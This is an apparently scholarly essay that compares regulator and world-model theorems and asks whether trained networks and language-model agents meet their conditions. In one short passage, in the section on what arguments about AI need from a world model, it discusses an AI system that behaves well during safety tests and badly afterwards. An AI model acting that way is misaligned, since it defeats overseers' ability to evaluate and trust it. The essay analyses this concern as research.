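Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, returned to regulation but measured success by how simple the outcome becomes. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but the shortest program that prints a thousand random bits is usually not much shorter than the bits themselves. Δ is how much less complex the world's output is with the regulator on than with it off. Here, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world's program. The number of bits saved is the shared information, M.

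The theorem assigns shorter programs a higher prior probability. After someone observes the regulated output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Ruffini presents this as a version of the claim that a regulator contains a model. He also infers that M is exponentially unlikely to fall far below Δ.

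That inference is invalid. Consider a world that emits a thousand random bits unless someone presses a mute button, which makes it emit zeros. A regulator that presses the button reduces the output's complexity by about a thousand bits. Its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits of information with the world. Each such world is extremely improbable, as the theorem requires, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so their combined probability is not small. The factor 2^(−Δ) is small because the unregulated world is complicated, whether or not the regulator contains any information about it.

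The theorem is therefore much weaker than the claim that successful regulators contain models. It limits the probability of each explanation but doesn't imply that any particular regulator shares information with its world. The shared information also need not concern the regulated process, since two programs can share bits because both contain the digits of π. Ruffini notes that his definition doesn't require a copy of the world's dynamics. Investigators would also have to estimate Δ, because no program can compute the complexity of every string.

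### Recoverable models and stored models

The most serious objection to Richens and colleagues' conclusion is that an agent need not store or use the model an outsider can recover from its behaviour. Two robots could give the same answers about the sticky door. One stores an estimate of 0.7 and calculates the better bet. The other looks up its answer in a table with eleven entries, "flash" for k from 0 to 6 and "beep" for k from 7 to 10. The investigator recovers 0.65 from both, but only the first robot has an estimate it could apply to a different question, such as how many pushes it will need before the door opens.

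The table contains the information, since someone who knew the test could read the switching point from it. But the investigator, not the second robot, chose the questions, put the answers in order and turned the switching point into a probability. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table for ten attempts at every transition would need about 21,000 entries, which is small for modern software.

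Such a table becomes less plausible as the range of goals grows, because no physical system could list an answer for every goal of even moderate depth. An agent that handles all of them must work out its answers from something more compact. But the proof relies on only a small subset of the goals, which a table can cover. Requiring fewer goals makes the theorem apply to more agents, including some that have no compact model. To rule out tables, the theorem would need a limit on the agent's size, much as Wentworth's needed a limit on memory.

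Richens and colleagues concede the main point. Their theorem establishes that a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use", and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They still consider the result stronger than a mere interpretation, because their procedure recovers the true probabilities of the environment, whereas representation theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts at random. This reply is sound. The machine that counted coin tosses allowed several consistent interpretations, with no reason to prefer one over another, but the probability recovered from a competent robot has to be close to 0.7, whichever value an observer might prefer.

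A second reply concerns the agent's internals. A neural network's policy is a function of its activations, the values it computes while handling an input, so Richens and colleagues conclude that the activations must encode the world model too. This is true only of the activations taken together across many questions. When the robot receives the goal with k = 7, its activations need to determine only that it should beep, which is one bit. The full set of answers depends on the network's fixed parameters, and the theorem doesn't imply that the network ever computes anything resembling 0.7.

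They also see an advantage in working from behaviour. Researchers who look for world models inside a network often train a second program to read them out, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the second program. The recovery procedure needs no such training and works even when the network's internals are secret. But it may miss knowledge that an agent has and uses badly. If an investigator assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. However, this assumes that the agent has a model, which was the point in dispute.

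Richens and colleagues hope that developers could extract accurate models from capable agents in environments that people don't understand. But the guarantee depends on the agent's failure rate, which compares its success with the best possible, and nobody knows the best possible in an unfamiliar environment. A developer could test the robot on the door goals, but that would mean pushing the door and counting the successes, which measures the probability without extracting it from the robot. Extraction would be useful only if competence on tasks that people can check were good evidence of competence on tasks they can't, and the theorem doesn't address that.

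Later work often cites the result without these limits. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments of AI agents, says the theorem establishes that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. Richens and colleagues summarised the result in much the same way, and they also thought it favoured agents with explicit models. But if every sufficiently general agent already encodes a model, the theorem gives no reason to build a separate one. Building one would have to be justified by other benefits, such as faster learning or easier inspection.

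Hidden states bring the theorems closer to requiring a stored model. Suppose someone locks the sticky door on certain days, and the robot can learn this only from a notice it passes each morning. The corridor looks the same every day, so to bet correctly in the afternoon, the robot must be in a different internal state on locked and unlocked days. Nayebi's results on memory cover this case. The robot must store the distinction and also use it, because giving it the other day's memory would change its bet. But it needs to remember only which kind of day it is, and its knowledge of what the door does on each kind of day can remain in a fixed table of answers.

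## Where the two theorems disagree about feedback, and why

The two theorems were published with contradictory claims about error feedback. Conant and Ashby called error-controlled regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because a regulator that detects a disturbance only through its effects can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. Five years later, Francis and Wonham proved that error feedback with an internal model brings the error to exactly zero, and that regulation must work this way to survive changes in the plant.

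After dismissing error control, Conant and Ashby wrote that the rest of their paper was about cause-controlled regulation, although much of it would also hold for error control. They therefore had cause control in mind when they stated their theorem, whereas Francis and Wonham studied error control. This difference counts against Thobani's description of the internal model principle as a later, more detailed elaboration of the good regulator theorem.

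### How success blocks information

Ashby had already argued against error control in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A thermostat on a water bath gets no information about a cold flask until the flask has begun to cool the water. If the thermostat held the temperature perfectly constant, the temperature would carry no information for it to respond to. Ashby concluded that the more successful such a regulator is, the more it blocks its own source of information, so its success can only be partial.

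The book also states a stronger result, which the earlier counter example can illustrate. The outcome there is Z = D − c, where D is the disturbance, c is the regulator's action, and sums wrap around after 3. Suppose the action is a fixed function of the outcome, c = f(Z). Then

D = Z + f(Z),

so each value of Z can occur with only one value of D. If D takes four values, Z must take four as well. The regulator has not reduced the variety of outcomes at all, whatever f is.

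This is true of the heated room too, but it matters less there. The rule u = −100y leaves an error of d/101, so each disturbance still produces a different error, and someone with a precise enough thermometer could work out d from y. The errors are as varied as before but about a hundred times smaller. Entropy does not measure that improvement because it does not depend on the size of the errors.

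A regulator with memory can escape the argument. Let M be its internal state, so that c = f(Z, M). Anyone who knows both Z and M can still work out D, which gives

H(Z) ≥ H(D|M),

where H(D|M) is the uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows M. If the past gives no clue to the next disturbance, memory doesn't help. If the past determines the next disturbance completely, this lower limit can fall to zero.

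### Random, irregular and regular disturbances

Suppose that D takes each of its four values with equal probability, independently at each step. A regulator that receives only past errors has no information about the current D, so whatever c it chooses, D − c is equally likely to be any of the four values. The outcome therefore has 2 bits of entropy, regardless of the regulator's memory or rule. A regulator with a sensor for D can keep the outcome at 0 without memory, using a lookup table that sets c equal to D. Conant and Ashby's claim is therefore correct for this disturbance.

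If D instead cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, the counter keeps Z at 0 after its first correction, even though its only input is the error Z. Its rule is c′ = c + 1 + Z.

In an intermediate case, D usually advances by 1 but has a 10% chance of stalling at each step. The past then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next D, so no regulator that sees only errors can get the outcome entropy below that. The counter reaches this limit, since it is right when D advances and one step ahead when D stalls. The table gives the outcome entropy per step after any initial correction.

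| Disturbance | Lookup table that reads D | Best regulator that sees only errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Cycle that stalls one time in ten | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Regular cycle | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The important factor is therefore how much new information the disturbance produces at each step. Francis and Wonham's exosystem produces none, because its present state determines its whole future. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the states have probabilities but no order, so the setup gives a regulator no way to predict the next state from earlier ones.

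Conant and Ashby's (1970) general claim that error control always leaves some variation is too strong. Conant had published the missing qualification a year earlier in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. A regular cycle is an extreme case of such a constraint.

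*An Introduction to Cybernetics* also says that discovering a constraint can make regulation possible where it seemed impossible. In one of its examples, draughts, sunshine and cold objects disturb a water bath in any order. There are 3⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹¹, possible sequences of 400 disturbances, but a lookup table with one correct response to each kind of disturbance can handle them all. It works because the same three disturbances keep recurring, whatever their order, whereas the counter relies on the order.

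### The cost of the first error

Ashby's argument still applies to the start of a regular cycle. The counter starts with no information about where in the cycle D begins, and it can get that information only from an error. If all four starting points are equally likely, the first error carries 2 bits of information and the later ones carry none. Over a hundred steps, that averages 0.02 bits per step, compared with 2 bits per step for the random disturbance. Francis and Wonham's theorem is about long-run behavior, so it doesn't account for this initial error.

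The heated room has a similar drawback. The integrator's value z changes at the rate y, so for z to rise from zero to a correction of 1, the temperature errors accumulated over time must equal 1. A more elaborate controller might spread the errors differently, but some error has to occur before it can respond. If even one error would be fatal, the regulator has to detect what would cause it. When some errors are less serious than others, Ashby thought small ones were worth accepting because they give a regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

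### Why the regular cycle requires four states

A regulator whose only input is the error needs at least four internal states to hold Z at 0 against the regular cycle. While the error stays at zero, the input is constant, so each internal state can produce only one action. The regulator has to produce the actions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, which requires a different state for each. The counter does this with four states.

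These states must also follow one another in the same order as the disturbance's states, so the regulator has copied the disturbance's dynamics. The proof would also work if Z stayed at 2 instead of 0, because the input would still be constant. A regulator that receives only the error must therefore also store the cycle to achieve minimal entropy, which is Conant and Ashby's measure of success.

The first step of this proof is Ashby's observation that a regulator that succeeds perfectly would block the channel that gives it information. Ashby concluded that perfect success was impossible, but the regulator could instead generate the necessary actions by itself. Wonham built Ashby's observation into his definition of error feedback.

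Less successful regulators can have fewer states. D is a function of Z and M, so the entropy of D is at most the sum of theirs. For a regulator with k internal states facing the regular cycle, this means

H(Z) ≥ 2 − log₂ k.

A regulator with two states must therefore leave at least 1 bit of outcome entropy. One that leaves exactly 1 bit plays either 0 or 2, and switches whenever Z is not 0. It soon settles into the cycle 0, 0, 2, 2, which leaves errors of 0, 1, 0, 1. It needs less memory because it uses its errors to time the switches.

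### Telling the counter from the lookup table

Suppose D cycles regularly, and an observer records D and c for both the counter and the lookup table, starting after the counter's first correction. The two records are identical, because c equals D at every step. Conant and Ashby's proof uses only the probabilities of the states, the probabilities of the actions given each state, and the function that determines outcomes. All of these are the same for both regulators, so the theorem can't distinguish a regulator that has stored the cycle from one that only reads the current value. It also can't distinguish the regular cycle from the random disturbance, since each value of D occurs a quarter of the time in both.

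The stalling cycle is another counterexample to Conant and Ashby's claim that their theorem applies however the regulator gets its information. The best regulator that sees only errors plays one more than the previous D. When D is 2, it plays 2 if D has just advanced from 1, but 3 if D has stalled, so its action is not a function of the current D. Including the previous value in the system's state could repair the claim, since Conant and Ashby allowed variables to depend on the past. The action would then be a function of the previous value alone.

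The internal model principle can be used to detect stored dynamics only if the regulator's inputs are restricted. Wonham's condition of error feedback is too weak, because a controller that reads the disturbance D can also meet it. Francis and Wonham's requirement that regulation continue when the plant changes is strong enough.

The need for such a restriction is a problem for attempts to derive the internal model principle from something more general. Ruffini describes the good regulator theorem and his own framework as more general than the principle, and writes that the principle follows when the target is exact regulation of a class of signals. But the lookup table already regulates the cycle exactly, so adding exactness to Conant and Ashby's theorem does not turn its function h into a stored cycle. Ruffini's shared information doesn't require a stored cycle either.

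*Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* calls the principle a special case of the minimal map theorem, which identifies the smallest sufficient summary with the posterior. This explains the number of states. For the regular cycle, the past determines the next D, so there are four possible posteriors, each giving 100% probability to a different value. For the random disturbance, the posterior is always 25% for each value, so one state is enough. However, the post's derivation of the linear principle assumes a loop in which the controller receives only the error, so it leaves out the part of Francis and Wonham's theorem that shows why a robust controller needs this feedback.

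### How variation forces a model

In the earlier example, the plant adds an unknown constant m, so Z = D + m − c and the lookup table holds Z at m. This is perfect regulation by Conant and Ashby's measure, because a constant outcome has zero entropy, but a permanent error by Francis and Wonham's. The two theories therefore differ on which regulator is inferior even when D is perfectly visible.

If D is random and m is unknown, neither the lookup table nor error feedback can hold Z at 0 alone. A regulator that uses both a sensor and the error can do it. It stores a correction k and follows the rules

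c = D + k and k′ = k + Z.

Since Z = m − k, the regulator calculates the correct k from the first error, and Z is 0 from then on. The regulator needs the sensor because D keeps producing new information, and it needs memory because m is hidden but constant. Its memory is an integrator and stores no information about D.

In this example, varying m between plants rules out the lookup table without requiring a more detailed model of the disturbance, but varying the disturbance's rule does require one. Suppose D advances by an unknown constant v at each step, where v is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the regulator sees only errors. The 16 combinations of D and v require 16 different sequences of actions. Once the error is zero, the regulator's internal state alone determines the sequence, so the regulator needs at least 16 states. A regulator that also stores an estimate of v, and adds each error to that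 estimate, can work with exactly 16.

Later tasks have a similar effect in the theorem from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, as do varied goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem. In each case, the regulator or agent must distinguish two situations only if treating them alike would make it fail at something it has to do.

This table compares the results by what is modeled, what counts as success, what has to vary to force the model, and which of the five senses of "contains a model" follows. "Nothing" in the fourth column means that the theorem requires no variation, so the model can often be trivial.

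| Result | What is modelled | Success | What must vary | Sense of "contains a model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | The regulated system's state | Lowest possible outcome entropy | Nothing | Mapping, possibly constant |
| Wentworth | What observations reveal about the system | Best expected utility on every task with the smallest memory | Later tasks | Mapping, held in memory |
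| Linear internal model principle | Exosystem | Zero error, even after small parameter changes | Plant parameters | Copied dynamics and most of a model in use |
| Sontag | Exosystem | Exact regulation by a system that responds to changes in its input | Input signals | Copied dynamics, after a change of coordinates |
| General version, assuming error feedback | Exosystem, as far as the controller distinguishes its states | Zero error, reached from every starting state | Nothing | Mapping that preserves the dynamics |
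| General version, assuming robustness | Exosystem, as far as the controller distinguishes its states | Zero error under all permitted changes | Exosystem and plant parameters | Copied dynamics |
| Virgo and colleagues | Environment, as an observer describes it | Staying in the good set | Nothing | None guaranteed |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities | A minimum fraction of the best success rate on every goal up to some depth | Goals | Approximate mapping from environments to policies |
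| Nayebi | Probabilities of tested events | Low average regret | Bets | Approximate mapping, held in memory if states are hidden |
| Ruffini | The world's program | Simpler output than without the regulator | Nothing | None guaranteed |

Conant and Ashby's theorem maps the states of one environment to individual actions, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem maps whole environments to whole policies. If the transition probabilities of two environments differ enough, no single policy can be competent in both.

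None of the results in the table guarantees a separable model, and they imply copied dynamics only where regulation is exact. The bound for regulators with fewer than four states shows that imperfect regulation can still require memory. But the bound only concerns the number of states, and doesn't determine whether the regulator would keep moving through them in the right order without the errors that drive it.

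## Whether trained AI systems meet the theorems' conditions

Engineers can check a theorem's conditions against a controller they designed, but with a neural network they have to check whatever training produced. Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of system. A policy network takes in observations, such as camera images, and returns actions. A feedforward policy network responds only to its current input, while a recurrent one also carries a hidden state from step to step. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a large language model a transcript of the task so far, carries out the command the model writes, and adds the result to the transcript.

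### What arguments about AI need from a world model

An argument that an AI system can plan must show that the system has a model in use, the fourth of the five senses. Because planning involves comparing actions, the model must also predict the results of actions the system will not take, including in states far from its target. The oscillator in the heated room is a model in use, but it can't make these predictions. A planner also needs some kind of search, although its model need not be a separate part of the system.

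Investigators who hope to find and read a system's model need it to be separable from the rest of the system. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes an interface in which the world model takes in observations, the search process queries it, and the system's goals refer to things the model represents. Investigators would also have to decode the model, and a task does not always determine how the model is encoded, as with the greenhouse controller.

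None of the five senses of "model" is enough to show that a model will hold in unfamiliar situations. The oscillator tuned to frequency 2 is a separable part that the controller uses, yet it leaves an error when the frequency changes to 2.1. Whether a model holds depends on how the copied rule extends beyond the cases that shaped it. The law of gravity and a rule about the shapes of orbits can predict the same planetary positions, but only the law of gravity also gives the force on each planet.

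Some arguments require much less. One is the worry that an AI system will behave well during safety tests and badly afterwards. This requires only that the system's internal state differ between tests and ordinary use, which is a mapping from situations to internal states. Nayebi's bound for memories that merge two histories applies if the two situations look the same at present but require opposite bets.

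### Checking the conditions

| Condition | Trained policy network | Language-model agent | Do the theorems cover an approximate version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regulation | Fails for continuous outcomes | Can hold for discrete outcomes | Only for observers |
| Autonomy at zero error | Fails | Fails, or holds trivially | No |
| Fixed exosystem | Holds in a fixed simulator | Fails | No |
| Robustness to parameter changes | Can hold over the range seen in training | Uncertain | Partly, for memory |
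| Minimal size | Fails | Fails | Partly, since some results don't need it |
| Competence over many goals | Fails for most single-task policies | Might hold on average | Yes |

#### Exact regulation

Training rarely brings a continuous error to exactly zero, because the reward for removing the last tiny error is negligible. Some networks also have trouble holding a constant correction. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) shows that a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, is exactly a small recurrent network with two memory values. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can't reproduce the controller on every input, because the controller's output grows without limit if the error stays at 1 forever, while an LSTM's hidden state stays within fixed bounds.

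A successful regulator never receives that input, however. In the heated room, the integrator settles at d/b, and a bounded network could produce that output. Holding any value within a range is harder. A single unit that feeds its output back to itself through the usual squashing function, h′ = tanh(wh + c), can rest at no more than three values, whereas an integrator can rest at any value. Training would have to produce either an approximation of the integrator that uses many units or one with a small leak. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues built the integrator into their network and trained only the weights that read its memory, so their success doesn't show that training would produce an integrator.

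In the simulations in *Event disturbance rejection* (2025), an internal model that differs slightly from the disturbance still keeps the plant's output close to zero, though not exactly zero. A theorem about trained networks would need the converse, that a small error implies an approximate copy. This is false in general, because the rule u = −100y can keep the error small without any internal states.

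In a linear loop, the controller is likely to contain an approximate copy when it can't use high gain at every frequency. Suppose the room faces a disturbance of frequency 2 and b is 1. To keep the error below 1% of the disturbance, the controller has to amplify errors of that frequency at least 98 times. It can amplify errors of every frequency that much, as the high-gain rule does, or it can respond strongly only near frequency 2, which requires an internal oscillation close to that frequency. Sensor noise and delays often make the first option impractical, but whether they do depends on the particular plant. Francis and Wonham's theorem doesn't cover that question, and Trumpf's approximate principle covers only observers.

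A language-model agent's outcomes are often discrete, so its error can be exactly zero. For example, an agent that has to keep all of a program's tests passing can have zero error for hours. The need for exactness is therefore not the main obstacle to such an agent meeting the theorems' conditions.

#### Autonomy and a fixed exosystem

Wonham's condition requires the controller to run by itself once the error is zero. Most policy networks violate it because they keep receiving and using observations at that point. A feedforward policy carries no state between steps, so it can't copy dynamics.

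A language-model agent can meet the condition in an uneventful environment. If an agent checks a server every minute and always reads "OK", each transcript has only one possible successor. But a growing transcript never repeats, and it keeps a record of how the task began. Thobani used these two properties to construct his rock example, so the agent's "model" may be equally trivial.

The internal model principle also needs an exosystem with a fixed rule. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) calls it standard to assume that the designer knows this rule, and leaves completely unknown exosystems to future work. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) relaxes the assumption somewhat by constructing an internal model that recovers the state of an exosystem with unknown parameters, which two widely used designs can't do. The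 construction shows that a suitable copy exists, but it doesn't show that training has to find one.

A policy trained in one simulator may face a fixed rule, at least until its developers move it to a real machine. A language-model agent usually doesn't, because its surroundings change in response to what it does. Its users answer its questions, and other programs react to its commands. One could count the users as part of the plant instead, but the internal model principle doesn't require a model of the plant.

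#### Robustness to parameter changes

Robot developers often vary masses and motor strengths in the simulator during training, so a policy may keep working over a range of plants. This resembles structural stability, the condition under which an exact linear regulator must use error feedback and contain a copy of the exosystem. A robust regulator doesn't need a copy if regulation can be inexact. For example, the rule u = −9y contains no copy but tolerates a change in the heater's strength.

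The results about memory depend less on exact optimality, since Yamin and colleagues' theorem also covers near-optimal agents that control one of several plants. For a language-model agent, developers would first have to specify which changes in its environment count as small. Ordinary software has no obvious scale for this, since changing one character in a file can make a program fail.

#### Minimal size

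Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and Wentworth's covers only the smallest sufficient memory. Developers usually give networks more capacity than a task needs, and language models often generate text partly at random. A language-model agent also lacks the bottleneck in Wentworth's theorem, because it can reread the transcript when a new task arrives.

His setup fits the network's parameters better. The training data shape the parameters, and developers then deploy the network without the data, before the tasks arrive. Suppose one network learns from records of a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and another from records of one that opens on 30%. If both later bet well on their doors when given the same question, their parameters must differ. The reasoning behind Nayebi's bounds supports this conclusion without requiring minimal size. But the reasoning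 gives only a mapping from training records to parameters, and doesn't show where in the network the difference lies.

Efficiency might favour a more explicit model. A commenter under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* imagined a computer that improves a fleet of robots by copying each day's best performers, where it is hard to say where the computer's world model is. To speed it up, engineers could train a predictor on the robots' videos and search for policies with good predicted results, which would give the computer a clear model and search process. The commenter suspected that many other architectures would also work, so the example gives a reason to expect separable models but does not prove that efficient systems must have them.

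#### Competence over many goals

Language-model agents are more likely to meet this condition than the others, because they accept goals in ordinary language. The available results also allow for random choices and occasional failures. But regret is as hard to measure on most real tasks as in an unfamiliar environment, and a wide range of goals may still omit the tests that a theorem needs.

Nayebi suggests offering advanced agents bets at many different odds in open-ended settings. A language-model agent could place these bets by answering questions. Its answers would show what it can predict when asked, but not whether it uses those predictions when it chooses its actions.

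Under further assumptions, an investigator can also use the bets to recover a rule for updating the predictions after each action and observation, which is closer to copied dynamics. For the guarantee to hold in an environment with two actions and two observations, where four tests summarise everything relevant about the past, the average regret must be below about 0.16%. That threshold applies even in a favourable case, where each of four known histories makes one test certain to succeed and the others certain to fail. Nayebi expects the assumptions to hold in restricted deployments that investigators can reset. The update rule is also part of the investigator's reconstruction, and the agent need not store it in that form.

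### Recurrent networks that learned to follow a target

In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 units and tracked how their weights changed. In one task, the network received the position of a sliding mass but not its velocity, and had to bring the mass to rest at a target. Early in training, it learned to apply a force proportional to the position.

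Pushing the mass according to its position alone can't work for long. If the push is σ times the position, each step multiplies the two modes of the combined system by 1 ± √σ. For a push towards the target, σ is negative, so both factors have magnitude √(1 + |σ|), which is greater than 1. At σ = −0.04, for example, the mass swings about 2% further with each step. The network stabilised the mass only after its recurrent weights had changed so that it could infer the velocity.

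Ger and Barak call this stage "building a world model". The experiment shows that training produced the memory, and the calculation shows that no rule of this form could have succeeded without one. The model is a small model of the plant, since the last position and the last push are enough to work out the velocity. There is no outside disturbance or moving target, so the internal model principle implies nothing about the task.

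A second task comes closer to the principle. A linear network controlled a cursor's acceleration to make it follow a target whose motion was a sum of sine waves. The frequencies were 0.1 and 0.3 Hz horizontally and 0.2 and 0.4 Hz vertically, with new random phases in each 30-second run. The network learned the frequencies one at a time, from lowest to highest. As it learned each one, the spectrum of its recurrent weights, which shows the rhythms the network can sustain by itself, changed in a way specific to that frequency.

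One would expect such changes if the network were acquiring a copy of the exosystem, but Francis and Wonham's theorem doesn't explain them. The plant never changed during training, and the runs were too short to test whether the error would go to zero and stay there. The network also received the target and cursor positions as separate inputs. These inputs still included the target's motion when the error was zero, so the network didn't have to generate that motion itself.

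A direct test would be to give the network only the error as input, vary the plant between runs, and hold the input at zero after training. A network with a good copy of the exosystem would keep producing the right wave for a while, whereas one that depended on its inputs would soon stop.

The same test would help to interpret *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), in which an agent with 256 LSTM units learned to produce a four-step interval and every unit came to oscillate once every four steps. The oscillation may be an internal clock, or the network may only be following its inputs, which can also repeat every four steps when the agent acts every four steps.

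### Editing a network's memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy depends on what its memory contains in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent policies on video games and on random 10-by-10 mazes. In the mazes, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. It attempted the same maze repeatedly and kept its hidden state between attempts.

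Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to that loop after a disturbance. Randomly initialised networks didn't do this. Li and colleagues attribute the loop to repeated observations driving the network into a regular cycle. Wonham's controller, by contrast, keeps its cycle going without any informative input.

They then compared the loops with the agents' routes and found ten independent patterns in the hidden states that correlated above 0.7 with features of the routes. In a control network forced to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three patterns.

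In the editing experiment, Li and colleagues gave agents part of the hidden state associated with the best route, keeping the dimensions most closely related to the routes and randomising the others. The agents then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only the route-related dimensions, the advantage disappeared.

The edits show that these policies use their memory, which correlations alone could not show. The theorems about memory also give a reason to expect similar memory use in any agent that does this well, since two mazes can look identical through a 3 by 3 window and still require different moves. No theorem implies that this information will be concentrated in a few dimensions.

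Li and colleagues write that the narrow view requires the agent to build an internal model of the maze. However, they compared its hidden states with routes, and an agent can repeat a solution by storing only the route. If the exit moved, an agent with a map could plan a new path, while an agent with only a route would have to explore again. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of memory than of planning.

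Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue instead that a recurrent policy's memory tracks how much a slight change in each variable in the environment would change the total future cost. On this account, a driving policy's memory might encode how urgently the car needs to slow down, without a forecast of where the other cars will go. The two interpretations can overlap, because the urgency depends on what the other cars are likely to do.

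Part of their evidence comes from networks they trained to have such states. With this extra training, the hidden states held information about future costs that a linear readout of the environment's state could not supply, and control of simulated humanoid robots improved. This shows that such a memory is useful, but ordinary training might not produce one.

### A model of orbits without a law of gravity

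Around 2023, several groups trained small programs to work out the board position from the internal activity of networks that had learned Othello. The results depended on how the researchers described the board, and didn't show whether the networks used that information. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task from a little data.

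The main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. A transformer is a type of network that can look back over the whole sequence at each step. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time from its own output. It therefore came close to copying the dynamics of the positions.

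Vafa and colleagues then trained the network briefly to output the gravitational force on each planet, and its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

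The network failed partly because the orbits contain little information about the planet's mass. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its path. The missing information can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance from the sun, which the network could work out from the positions. A formula search on poor predictions will also tend to produce strange formulas. The result is therefore better evidence that the network had no single law of force than that it had learned five different laws.

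None of the theorems implied that the network would learn Newton's law. Its original task was to predict positions, and Kepler could do that from the shapes of orbits. The experiment counts against using the theorems to argue that a model will carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't refute the theorems themselves. In earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, a network did recover the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

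#### Squares, boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on a game in which a counter on a line of five squares moves left, moves right or stays put. They gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that keeps track of the counter's square should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end on the same square, and should not systematically give the same label to sequences that end on different squares. An LSTM scored 0.78 on the first property and 0.92 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

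Every network's top prediction for the next move was legal, but this is weak evidence of a model. Staying put is legal on every square, so a network that always predicted it would also have a perfect record, much like the regulator that always plays 0.

The difference between the LSTM and the transformer fits the theorems about memory. The second and third squares allow the same moves now, but moving left twice is legal only from the third. An LSTM has no access to earlier moves, so its state must distinguish the two squares to predict later moves correctly. A transformer can count the moves again from the beginning each time. But the LSTM did no better than the transformer at Othello, so limited memory can't be the whole explanation.

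In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while a transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Its training had rewarded legal moves, and it had recovered enough of the board to find them. This is consistent with Nayebi's point that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test.

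Networks with better scores for tracking the board also did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. The test can therefore help developers estimate how well a network will apply what it has learned to new tasks, whether it meets any theorem's conditions or not. The orbit network was far smaller than the models behind current AI agents, so its failure doesn't show that they would fail too.
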